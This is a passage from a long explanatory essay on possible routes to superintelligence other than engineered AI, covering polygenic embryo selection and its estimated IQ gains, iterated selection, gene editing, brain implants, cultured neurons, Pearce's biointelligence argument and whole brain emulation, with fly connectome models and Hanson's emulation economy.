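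Although Kleiner has his own doubts about conscious software, his reply to Seth, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. An engineer could presumably build a robot that predicts its own internal condition and acts to keep it stable, and perhaps one that replaces its own parts. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, goes further. It argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and the surprising abilities of very simple systems, make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what materials could support consciousness. Seth might accept some of this, since he says that life need not be based on carbon, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or more lifelike. He mainly objects to the assumption that ordinary digital computers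 will become conscious simply by becoming smarter, and the replies do little to defend that assumption.

The objections to digital consciousness could also apply to digital intelligence. Seth thinks consciousness and intelligence are probably separable in principle but allows that consciousness may be useful, or even necessary, for some kinds of intelligence. If it were necessary and also required living tissue, digital minds would keep failing at some tasks however much computing power they had. Pearce in effect predicts that such tasks exist, since he holds that a full superintelligence must be conscious and that digital computers never will be. To test his prediction, someone would have to name the tasks in advance.

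## Enhanced human brains

Neurons already support minds, which some people doubt silicon can do. The open questions about biological superintelligence are how much living brains could improve and how long that would take.

Human brains could probably be improved somewhat. Nick Bostrom calls humans the stupidest biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation (quoted in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Nick Bostrom*). We filled that niche because we got there first, and nothing suggests that evolution had reached a limit by then.

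### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that anyone can buy today. It relies on ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Researchers get those estimates by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. The clinic then implants the embryo with the highest score.

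Compared with implanting one of the embryos at random, the average gain in IQ is

gain = i(n) × r × 15/√2.

Here n is the number of embryos, i(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which test makers set. The formula includes √2 because the embryos are siblings. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that genetic variance among siblings is half of the variance in the population, so the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2.

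With ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. If the score explains 5% of the variance in IQ, r is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224. The gain is then 1.54 × 0.224 × 10.6, a little over 3.6 points.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, got similar results by simulating embryos from the genomes of real people. They ranked the embryos with a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the best of ten gained about 3 points. Choosing the best of five, which is about how many usable embryos a typical IVF cycle yields, gained about 2.5.

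Five years earlier, the best-known estimate had been almost four times as high. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). They expected selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. For the calculation, they assumed that the relevant differences among siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. The formula produces 7.5 only if the score explains half of the variance in IQ. *SRG 4*, a set of notes from the same reading group on Bostrom's book, cites an estimate that common genetic variants explain about half of the variation in adults' fluid intelligence. A gain of 11.5 points would therefore require a roughly perfect score, whereas a clinic could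 have delivered 3 points in 2019.

Scores have improved a lot since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), a paper from the embryo-screening company Herasight, tested a new score on 4,642 sibling pairs in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The score explained 16% of the variance in a short reasoning test. Some of that accuracy could come from family circumstances that correlate with certain genes, but those circumstances don't help parents choose between their embryos. The blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore stresses checking whether the sibling with the higher score does better. In Herasight's data, comparing siblings lowered the correlation only from 0.41 to 0.36.

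The company's researchers then adjusted the sibling figure upwards, to about 0.45, because a 13-question test measures intelligence imprecisely, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. This seems fair, since parents presumably care more about a child's ability than about a score on one short test. But the headline gain therefore depends on an estimate of how imprecise the test is.

| Assumed accuracy of the score | r | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
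|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of variance, close to the score that Karavani and colleagues used | 0.22 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Herasight's score among siblings, before adjustment | 0.36 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Herasight's score among siblings, adjusted for a noisy test | 0.45 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Half of variance, as Shulman and Bostrom in effect assumed | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The essay *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates a ceiling of about 9 points for the best of ten embryos, assuming that common variants explain a third of the variance in test scores. If that is right, Herasight's score already captures most of the gain that common variants can offer. Increasing the number of embryos from ten to 1,000 would raise i(n) to 3.24, which would only about double the gain.

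These are averages, and individual children would vary widely. Karavani and colleagues modeled a score that explains 15% of the variance, close to what Herasight now reports. For a couple of average intelligence choosing among ten embryos, the child's expected IQ was 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125. The child had about a one in four chance of scoring below the population average.

Herasight has not published everything needed to calculate its score, so outsiders can repeat its analysis only with a weaker public score. Herasight's score also works less well for people whose ancestors did not come from Europe. Its effect in African American children was about two-thirds as large as in European American children.

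Companies already sell polygenic embryo tests despite these problems. Eurofertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*, a fertility blog's guide to the industry, reports that Genomic Prediction launched the first commercial test in 2019 and that about 150 clinics offer it. Genomic Prediction and its competitor Orchid mainly sell predictions about disease, while Herasight openly sells one about cognitive ability. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and little compels the companies to reveal which studies they rely on.

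A gain of seven points would matter to a family and might matter a great deal across a whole country, but it is nowhere near superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, average test scores rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, so better nutrition, schooling and other causes achieved as much in 25 years. Selection is also limited to what two particular parents can produce, so most of the children it improves would still be less able than the best minds alive.

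### Many generations in a laboratory

Selection could accomplish far more if it did not have to stop after one generation. Shulman proposed a way to continue in 2009, now known as iterated embryo selection. As *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes the later paper, it would work like this:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and pick those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
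3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make a new generation of embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then implant an embryo.

If every round added seven points, ten rounds would add 70 points in about five years. The real total would probably be smaller, because selection uses up the variation it works on, and a score based on ordinary people may fail for combinations of genes that no person has ever had. Inbreeding is also a problem, since it brings harmful recessive variants together. Shulman and Bostrom suggested avoiding this by starting with many donors or using some of the selection to remove those variants. Either way, the child would be much less closely related than usual to the people raising it, which could put parents off. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a forum for effective altruists, suggests the technique could in theory raise a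 heritable trait by several standard deviations.

Such a gain is hard to interpret because IQ measures where someone stands relative to other people. With eight billion people alive, the highest scorer would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of roughly 195, so a figure of 250 is an extrapolation beyond the range of living people. Bostrom thought that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. That is a reasonable guess about where the extrapolation leads, and such people would come closer to superintelligence than anything else in this section.

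The main technical obstacle is step 2, because nobody can yet reliably turn human embryonic stem cells into working sperm and eggs. Another version of the *Iterated embryo selection* entry cites a median forecast of 2036 from the forecasting site Metaculus for the first live birth from such cells. The public may also object. In three surveys, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that attitudes to IVF were similarly negative until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply. This comparison may be too optimistic, since people would have to accept much more with iterated selection than they did with IVF. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose abstract appears in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, calls the technique "in vitro eugenics" because scientists would be breeding several human generations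 in a laboratory.

The child then has to grow up. If the forecast for 2036 is right, five years of selection follow immediately, and the child becomes a productive researcher at 25, the first results will arrive in 2066. A cautious programme would take longer, because it would check whether the first children were healthy before creating many more. Better technology could shorten almost every part of this timetable except childhood, which nobody has a serious proposal for speeding up.

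### Editing genes

Gene editing changes DNA directly instead of waiting for a lucky combination, but it is a harder way to raise intelligence than selection. Thousands of variants influence intelligence, most of them very slightly, so an editor would have to make many changes to one embryo, each with some risk of damaging something else.

The editor would also need to know which variants to change, and a polygenic score does not contain this information. Many variants in a score predict intelligence only because they lie close to others that actually affect the brain, and people usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Selecting an embryo with one of these markers therefore brings the useful variant too, but editing in the marker alone would bring no benefit. *SRG 4* mentions an alternative that Bostrom discussed as "spell-checking", which would remove the rare mutations that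 everybody carries. This requires less knowledge, because an editor could replace each rare variant with the common one, assuming that most rare variants are slightly harmful. It still requires a very large number of accurate edits.

Side effects are a further difficulty. Pearce, who favours gene editing, cites an experiment in which Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then alters a second gene to dull the pain. The second change has effects of its own, and the number of interactions to keep track of grows quickly. He expects software to help, and it may, but he concedes that trials in animals as long-lived as humans would take decades.

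### Wiring the brain to a computer

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain, or stimulates it, so that a person can exchange information with a machine without using muscles or senses. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes an implantable one. Musk has argued that people will need such devices to keep up with AI, because humans think much faster than they can type or talk. In 2018 he called this "a bandwidth problem" that a faster connection between the brain and the computer would solve.

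Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, call this belief "the Musk illusion". They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whichever part of the body carries it out. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To calculate the rate for an activity, they work out how many different actions that mattered to the task a person could have taken, then divide the information in that choice by the time it took.

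A good typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

To check whether slow fingers explain the result, Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before they act on it. Competitors in blindfolded speedcubing study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. In one record attempt the competitor studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of just under 12 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands are not limiting a much faster mind. A champion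 at memorising shuffled packs of cards reached about 18 bits per second.

The estimate is rough, since Zheng and Meister's own list of tasks ranges from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, and studies of reading and speech give figures of up to 45. But the cone cells of a single eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the gap between input and output would still need explaining even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five. Zheng and Meister attribute the gap partly to the senses processing a whole scene at once, whereas people can follow only one train of thought at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate he could also achieve by telephone.

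This is a strong reply to Musk, but not a conclusive one. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they do not rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Nobody has measured such a stream, and Jiang doubts that it exists, because a brain can produce rich behaviour from a few slow decisions. For example, a person solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn only a few times per second, while trained movements, reflexes and touch control the fingers.

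The rate also measures how quickly people make choices, not the quality of those choices. A physicist could state a revolutionary theory in a few hundred bits, and a much wider channel would not give an ordinary person that physicist's ability. A person with a narrow channel could still be superintelligent, but could not direct a fast digital partner in much detail.

Current implants have the more modest goal of restoring lost abilities. In a 2021 trial, a paralysed person imagined writing by hand and an implant decoded 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second. By 2023, another implant was decoding attempted speech at 62 words per minute, about half the typist's speed. In July 2026, Jiang described systems that decode attempted speech at high rates and reconstruct some of the meaning of language that people hear or imagine. This is an enormous improvement for people who cannot speak,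 and it brings them closer to the ordinary human rate of communication. Nobody has shown an implant that takes a healthy person far beyond that rate.

Jiang expects the benefits to level off as implants get better. More electrodes record more brain activity, but much of it isn't anything the person means to express. A word may be active in the brain because the person is about to say it, has just read it or has decided to keep it to themselves. The person still has to choose and confirm which words the machine sends, and they can only do that as fast as they can make decisions. Software that guesses the next word reduces the number of confirmations, as it does on a phone.

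In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that brain implants would produce superintelligence. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and few healthy people would accept such risks without a very large benefit. People can already get most of the benefit by looking at a screen, which uses an optic nerve and a visual cortex that evolution has improved over a long time. Sending data into the brain faster would not help unless the rest of the brain could keep up. Upgrading all the parts that interpret the data would amount to replacing most of the brain with a computer, and anyone who could build that computer would not need to connect it to a person.

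He also thought people would be unable to download knowledge directly from one brain to another, because every brain stores concepts in its own way. Jiang makes a similar point about physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on their particular hands, muscles and habits of correcting errors, so copying their cortical activity into someone else's cortex would not let that person play. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise.

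Surgical risk should decline with time, but an implant's manufacturer may also fail and leave its users without support. Zheng and Meister report that this happened with early retinal implants, which stimulate cells in the eyes of blind people. The major companies behind them went out of business, and patients were left with unsupported hardware. Anyone who depended on an implant for most of their intelligence would have more to lose.

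### When most of the thinking happens elsewhere

If brain implants did become safe and fast, a person could use one to work with a very capable AI, and the pair might outperform everyone else alive. But if the AI did nearly all of the work, the pair would hardly be a biological superintelligence, even with the chips inside the person's skull.

At 10 bits per second, a person who is awake for 16 hours can contribute at most 576,000 bits of decisions a day, or about 72 kilobytes. That could be enough to make the human contribution essential if the AI would not have chosen equally well alone. A chief executive, for example, sends little information to most of the company but can still determine what it does.

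In 2014, one reader of *SRG 4* argued that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first replied that the AI would have serious gaps, which human initiative and creativity would fill. That described the AI of 2014 well, but the gaps have narrowed a great deal since. In chess, which changed in the same way earlier, a competent player with a laptop could for some years beat both grandmasters and stronger programs, but the programs improved until the human partner had almost nothing to add.

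Pearce would still count a person with many implanted chips as biological because, in his view, only the person's neurons have experiences. Someone who cares mainly about what the system can do would classify it by which part solves the problems, and so could count the same person as digital.

### Neurons in a dish

Brain tissue grown in a laboratory would avoid several of these problems. It does not require parents or a birth, and because no skull limits its size, engineers could in principle keep adding to it. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported that about 800,000 living neurons on a grid of electrodes had got better at the video game Pong. The company has since started selling a device that keeps neurons alive and lets customers program the cells' inputs.

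A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, more than 100,000 times as many as the culture. Oxygen penetrates only a fraction of a millimetre into tissue without blood vessels, so the cells in the middle of a large clump die. A brain-sized culture would therefore need something like a circulatory system.

Cultured brain tissue would also need training. A human brain becomes intelligent by controlling a body and dealing with other people for years, and nobody knows how to provide the equivalent through electrodes. Even if one culture were trained, its owners would have to repeat the training for each new one, because they could not copy what the first had learned. For now, cultured tissue is a research tool for studying how neurons learn, and it has not done any useful computing that a cheap chip cannot do better.

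### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

Pearce's 2012 essay is the most ambitious case for the biological route. It adapts Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Humans would rewrite their own genes to become more intelligent, use the extra intelligence to rewrite them better, and continue until their descendants were superintelligent. A reader of *SRG 4* made the same substitution, replacing "machine" with "person" in Good's definition. The argument still works quite well with this change, and the main difference is how long each cycle takes.

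Pearce accepts this if the changes have to pass from parents to children. He expects that process to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and says it would not be a "BioSingularity". His faster version depends on adults editing the genes in their own bodies, so that they could try one change after another without waiting for a child to grow up. He also expects them to grow new neurons from stem cells and reshape their skulls to make room. Few would need detailed knowledge of genetics, because easy-to-use software would do the difficult parts. They would test each change in computer simulations before trying it.

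Gene editing may be less effective in adults because many of the genes that influence intelligence probably do so by guiding how the brain develops, and an adult's brain has already developed. Pearce does not really answer this problem. Changing a receptor gene may still alter how a neuron responds, as it did in Tsien's mice, although they had the extra copies from the start. But changing a gene that helped lay out the cortex before birth may do nothing at 40.

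Pearce prefers biology because of his view of what intelligence includes. He lists six abilities that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would need, including building a unified picture of the world, understanding other minds and exploring different states of consciousness. He thinks faster computers clearly improve only one of the six, the rule-following mathematical and verbal reasoning that IQ tests measure. This was easier to believe in 2012, before AI models became much better at interpreting images and working out what people want. Those skills belong, at least in part, to the abilities he expected to lag behind. HedWeb (2026), an apparently AI-drafted update of the essay on Pearce's website, calls the rise of these models the biggest philosophical challenge to his thesis since 2012.

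Pearce could reply that the models imitate these abilities without having any experience. His argument that experience makes a practical difference relies on an unusual theory. He suggests that the brain uses quantum coherence, in which many particles behave as a single system, to bind colours, shapes and sounds into one scene. On this theory, brains are extremely fast and ordinary computers are slow. Pearce acknowledges that this is not a mainstream view, and he cites Tegmark's estimate that heat would destroy any such coherence in the brain within about 10^-13 seconds. He thinks that even such brief states could matter, but most researchers disagree. Without the quantum theory, his claim about speed has little support.

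The usual objection to this programme is that living tissue has physical limits that no choice of genes can remove. Neurons send signals slowly, and a bigger brain needs more energy and gives off more heat. Even if surgeons could enlarge the skull, signals would have further to travel. Evolution has partly overcome these limits. Jiang reports that the main brain rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals whose brain volumes differ by a factor of several thousand, perhaps because a small number of thick, fast nerve fibres make up for the greater distances. There is therefore no obvious reason why a brain somewhat larger than ours could not work, though this reasoning does not extend to a brain the size of a warehouse.

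Learning speed may limit enhanced brains more than their size does. Zheng and Meister estimate that the connections in a brain could store up to 50 terabytes. A person who took in 10 bits per second without ever sleeping would absorb about one gigabyte by the age of 25, and less than four in a century. Enhanced people might well learn faster than this, or get more out of what they learned. But to count as superintelligent, they would have to beat the best specialists in practically every field. One reader of *SRG 4* pointed out that even a person three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann would not have time to become an expert in every field. Such a person could probably master any field they chose. A group of such people could cover every field, but that would be a collective superintelligence.

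In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom argued that enhancement would not let people keep up with machines, because the limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in any biological cortex. Smarter people would be better at computer science, he argued, so enhancement would only make machines overtake humans sooner. He still thought that enhancing people first was perhaps the most attractive path, since it would seem better on balance to have more competent humans in charge of building the machines.

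## Emulated human brains

Whole brain emulation would reproduce the design of a human brain on a computer. The resulting mind would be digital, but shaped by evolution and a human life rather than designed by engineers. It therefore falls between biological and digital superintelligence, and might have only some of the advantages people expect from digital minds.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the standard plan for emulating a human brain, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about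 a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not.

### Scanning, translating and simulating

The first of the plan's three steps is to scan the brain, which destroys it. Technicians preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop's participants thought a scan would need to resolve details of 5 by 5 nanometres in slices 50 nanometres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at a similar resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes) before compression.

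The next step is to turn the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, follows each neuron from one slice to the next, finds the synapses where neurons connect and sorts the cells into types. People then correct its mistakes. The software must also estimate properties that the images may not show, such as how strongly each synapse acts. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 100 billion or so neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because human neurons are much larger than those of a young fish.

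The last step is to run the model. A computer repeatedly applies the rules for each part, while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million operations per second. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would take up 1.5 to 3 petabytes. The best single chip they mention holds 288 gigabytes, so the model would need more than 5,000 of them for memory alone. Large AI companies already own more hardware than that. Zanichelli and colleagues expect memory and the connections between chips to cause more trouble than processing power.

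None of these steps requires a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers need to know how each part responds to its neighbours, but not why a piece of cortex is laid out as it is. If the emulation reproduces the parts correctly, it should reproduce the thinking too. Sandberg and Bostrom add that some understanding is necessary in practice, because someone has to decide which data matter.

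### How much detail an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom hope that brains have what physicists call scale separation, meaning that small-scale events affect the larger scale only through a few summary quantities. A brain could then be emulated without modeling every atom. The idea is close to the informational closure that Seth describes. Computers have scale separation, but turbulent fluids do not, so predicting their large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. If brains also lack scale separation at every scale a computer could handle, emulation is infeasible.

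The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. At level 4, a model tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of its synapses. Level 5 adds the currents and ion channels in different parts of each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected that an emulation would need a level of detail between levels 4 and 6. Two thought that early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. The poll is almost twenty years old and recorded only guesses, but nobody has yet done the experiments that would replace them with evidence.

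The right level also depends on what the emulation is for. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn like a human being, but not like any particular person. An individual emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills, so the scan would have to capture whatever stores them. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing this on a simple animal first, by training it, scanning it and checking whether the emulation still shows the trained response.

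### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Forty years later, no one has accurately emulated the worm. Models can make a simulated worm crawl and respond to simple sensations, but they do not reproduce everything a real worm does.

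An experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe shows part of the reason. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Electron microscopes reveal little about these chemicals or the receptors that detect them. A connectome also records connections at a single moment, so an emulation that could learn would need rules for how they change.

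Recording a living brain's activity can supply some of the missing values, but no method has yet captured every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Recording will probably fall further behind structural mapping, because technicians can take years to slice a dead brain but have to record a living one as it works. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to larger brains.

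### What researchers have mapped and modelled

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Crawling, simple responses |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing still being checked in 2025 | Holding the eyes steady, swimming to keep position |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, including the nerve cord | Whole nervous system | Parts of feeding, grooming, walking and learning |
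| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About 100 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Tests of computing capacity with simplified neurons |

The fruit fly has the largest nervous system that anyone has mapped completely. Researchers finished mapping a female's brain in 2024. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male's brain and nerve cord.

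Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a working model of the female's brain with 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and the modellers adjusted only one parameter, the effect of a single synapse. They then activated 106 types of neuron in the model and in living flies, and checked whether each type made the fly extend its proboscis to feed. The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types. Predicting "no" every time would have been correct for 92, but the model identified 10 of the 14 types that cause the movement, with only one false alarm. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated the feeding neuron in 1 run out of 100 instead of all of them,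 so the model's success depended on the real wiring.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a simulated fly walking to some food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result than the announcement. The company connected Shiu's model to an existing simulation of a fly's body, and a handful of the brain's output neurons steer controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The fly's visual neurons are active but have little effect on what it does.

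Two weeks later, researchers led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton demonstrated a problem with trained controllers. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they got a network based on a worm's connectome to control a fly's body. If such a network can make the body walk, walking is poor evidence that a model contains a fly's brain.

A better test is to scramble the wiring and see what stops working. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, using models of the fly's leg circuits built from two connectomes, with no trained parts. Their main comparison used 30 rewired versions of each connectome, which kept features such as the number of connections. Many of these produced a rhythm at least as strong as the real network's, but none matched the real wiring at making opposing muscles take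 turns. On that measure, the two real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while their rewired versions scored at most 0.14 and 0.08. In these models, coordination therefore depends on the specific wiring much more than rhythm does.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of another female fly's brain and nerve cord, using 172,433 model neurons and no training. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, compared with 18% when its wiring was scrambled and about 7% for a random walk.

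The brain does less of the navigating than these figures suggest. A hand-written rule calculates the turn by comparing the smell on the fly's left and right. The network mainly supplies one number, a measure of how attractive the smell is. When Minnick and colleagues removed the mushroom body, the part of the brain that produces this number, the fly stopped finding the sources. It found all of them again after they fixed the number at a suitable value by hand.

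Their other tests show what the connectome leaves out. Seven of 15 pathways with known effects behaved as they should. One failure involved the neuron that triggers an emergency take-off. This neuron relies partly on electrical connections that the map does not include, and adding a substitute by hand fixed the problem. The model also responded far too strongly to smells, with 68% of the cells that encode them firing, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. Most kept firing after the smell had gone. As a result, the simulated fly learned to avoid a smell even if the punishment came without it. Learning worked properly only after Minnick and colleagues cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. They knew the right range because other researchers had measured it in living flies, but no such measurement exists for most of the human brain.

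Maps of mammal brains are much less complete. The MICrONS project's map, published in 2025, covers 0.2% of a mouse's brain and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest comparable map of a human brain covers less than a millionth of it, and as of 2025 people had fully checked 104 of its neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of data. However well that model predicts, it will be a simulation, like the diary model, unless its internal workings also match the brain's.

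### What an emulation would gain

Operators could pause, back up and copy an emulated person from the first day. Researchers can already do this with the fly models. Minnick and colleagues ran one network as 20 "flies" with different random inputs, damaged some of them and started again from an intact copy.

An emulation's speed is less certain. It would run faster than a living brain only if the computer could apply the emulation's rules faster than real time, and the first emulations might run slower. Faster hardware would then speed them up without further neuroscience.

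Editing an emulation would be at least as hard as editing today's AI models. The file would list every synapse without identifying which ones help the person do algebra. Sandberg and Bostrom think it is entirely possible to know all the parts of a brain and how they interact without understanding how they produce intelligence.

Minnick and colleagues made a useful edit that turned their fly's attraction to a smell into avoidance. They knew which synapses to weaken because biologists had studied that kind of learning in flies for decades. Nobody has similar knowledge of which synapses to change to improve mathematical talent. Engineers could instead try random changes on thousands of copies, as Sotala suggested for digital minds in general, but each failed experiment might damage a person.

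Merging memories would be harder still. Suppose two emulated copies of a lawyer spend a week on different cases. Each copy would strengthen some synapses, weaken others and perhaps grow new ones, so the two files would no longer match. Adding one copy's changes to the other might produce a lawyer who remembers both cases, or it might garble both memories. Copies of an AI model can pool what they learn because engineers use a training method that allows it, but brains faced no evolutionary pressure to be compatible with one another.

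A faithful emulation would also keep human weaknesses. It would presumably get bored, need sleep and forget names, although its operators could avoid some tiredness by restoring a rested copy. If Zheng and Meister are right that people act at about 10 bits per second, the emulation would too, measured in the time it experienced.

### Hanson's society of emulations

The economist Robin Hanson wrote the fullest account of what emulations would do to the world in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. The book makes three main assumptions. The first is that cheap emulations arrive before any other kind of AI can do most human jobs. The second is that people can copy emulations and change their speed, but can make only small changes to how they think. The third is that governments do not prevent competition, so ordinary economics applies.

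Most of Hanson's conclusions follow from the cost of copying. Suppose an emulated accountant earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Running another copy makes a profit of $49 an hour, so people keep adding copies until accountants' pay falls close to $1. Hanson therefore expects a huge population and wages near the cost of hardware. Employers would want copies of the best workers, so most emulations would descend from a few hundred people. Many would exist for only a few hours, to do one task, before ending or retiring to a slower speed. A typical emulation would think about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy might double every month or so. Biological humans could not compete for jobs, and those with investments would live on them.

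Hanson judged from past progress that other forms of AI would need centuries to reach the human level, which now looks wrong. Ten years later, AI systems prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove, while the best model of a fly passes about half of its tests. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. AI might speed up their work a great deal, but employers would then already have capable AI and less reason to hire emulations.

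Partial success could also undermine the plan. Sandberg and Bostrom list better AI among the likely by-products of emulation research. Someone who had worked out how a piece of cortex learns could use that knowledge to build a new kind of mind before anyone's brain had been completely scanned.

Hanson's assumption that emulations would stay hard to modify also seems implausible. He expects the era to last only a year or two by the calendar, but an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would experience one or two thousand years in that time, which seems long enough for a revolution in neuroscience. Many emulations would be excellent scientists, with perfect access to their own brains and strong financial reasons to improve them.

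The assumption about competition is easier to defend. Governments could limit copying or set a minimum wage for emulations, and many voters would want them to. But if a single country allowed unlimited copying and its economy doubled every month, that economy would soon be larger than all the others combined, so such restrictions would work only if nearly every country adopted them.

The wage argument applies to any mind, emulated or not, that can do a person's job and costs little to copy, so it may fit ordinary AI better than it fits emulated people.

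### Whether one emulated person is superintelligent

An emulation that is faithful to one person and runs at normal speed has the same abilities as that person, so it is not superintelligent. Even an emulation of the world's best chemist would only match the original at chemistry, and would be worse than some other people at negotiation. It would fall well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and further short of Genewein and colleagues' standard.

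An emulated human brain would still be digital, which is why people discuss emulations alongside superintelligence. Running one much faster would produce a speed superintelligence, though more time might not help it follow an argument that the original person could not follow in a year. Running many copies together could produce a collective superintelligence. Both would need more hardware but no new discoveries about the brain.

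Turning an emulation into a quality superintelligence would require those discoveries, because somebody would have to change how it thinks. Each change would make it less like the person it came from. After enough changes, its origin would be the main difference between it and an engineered AI.

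## Organisations and networks of people

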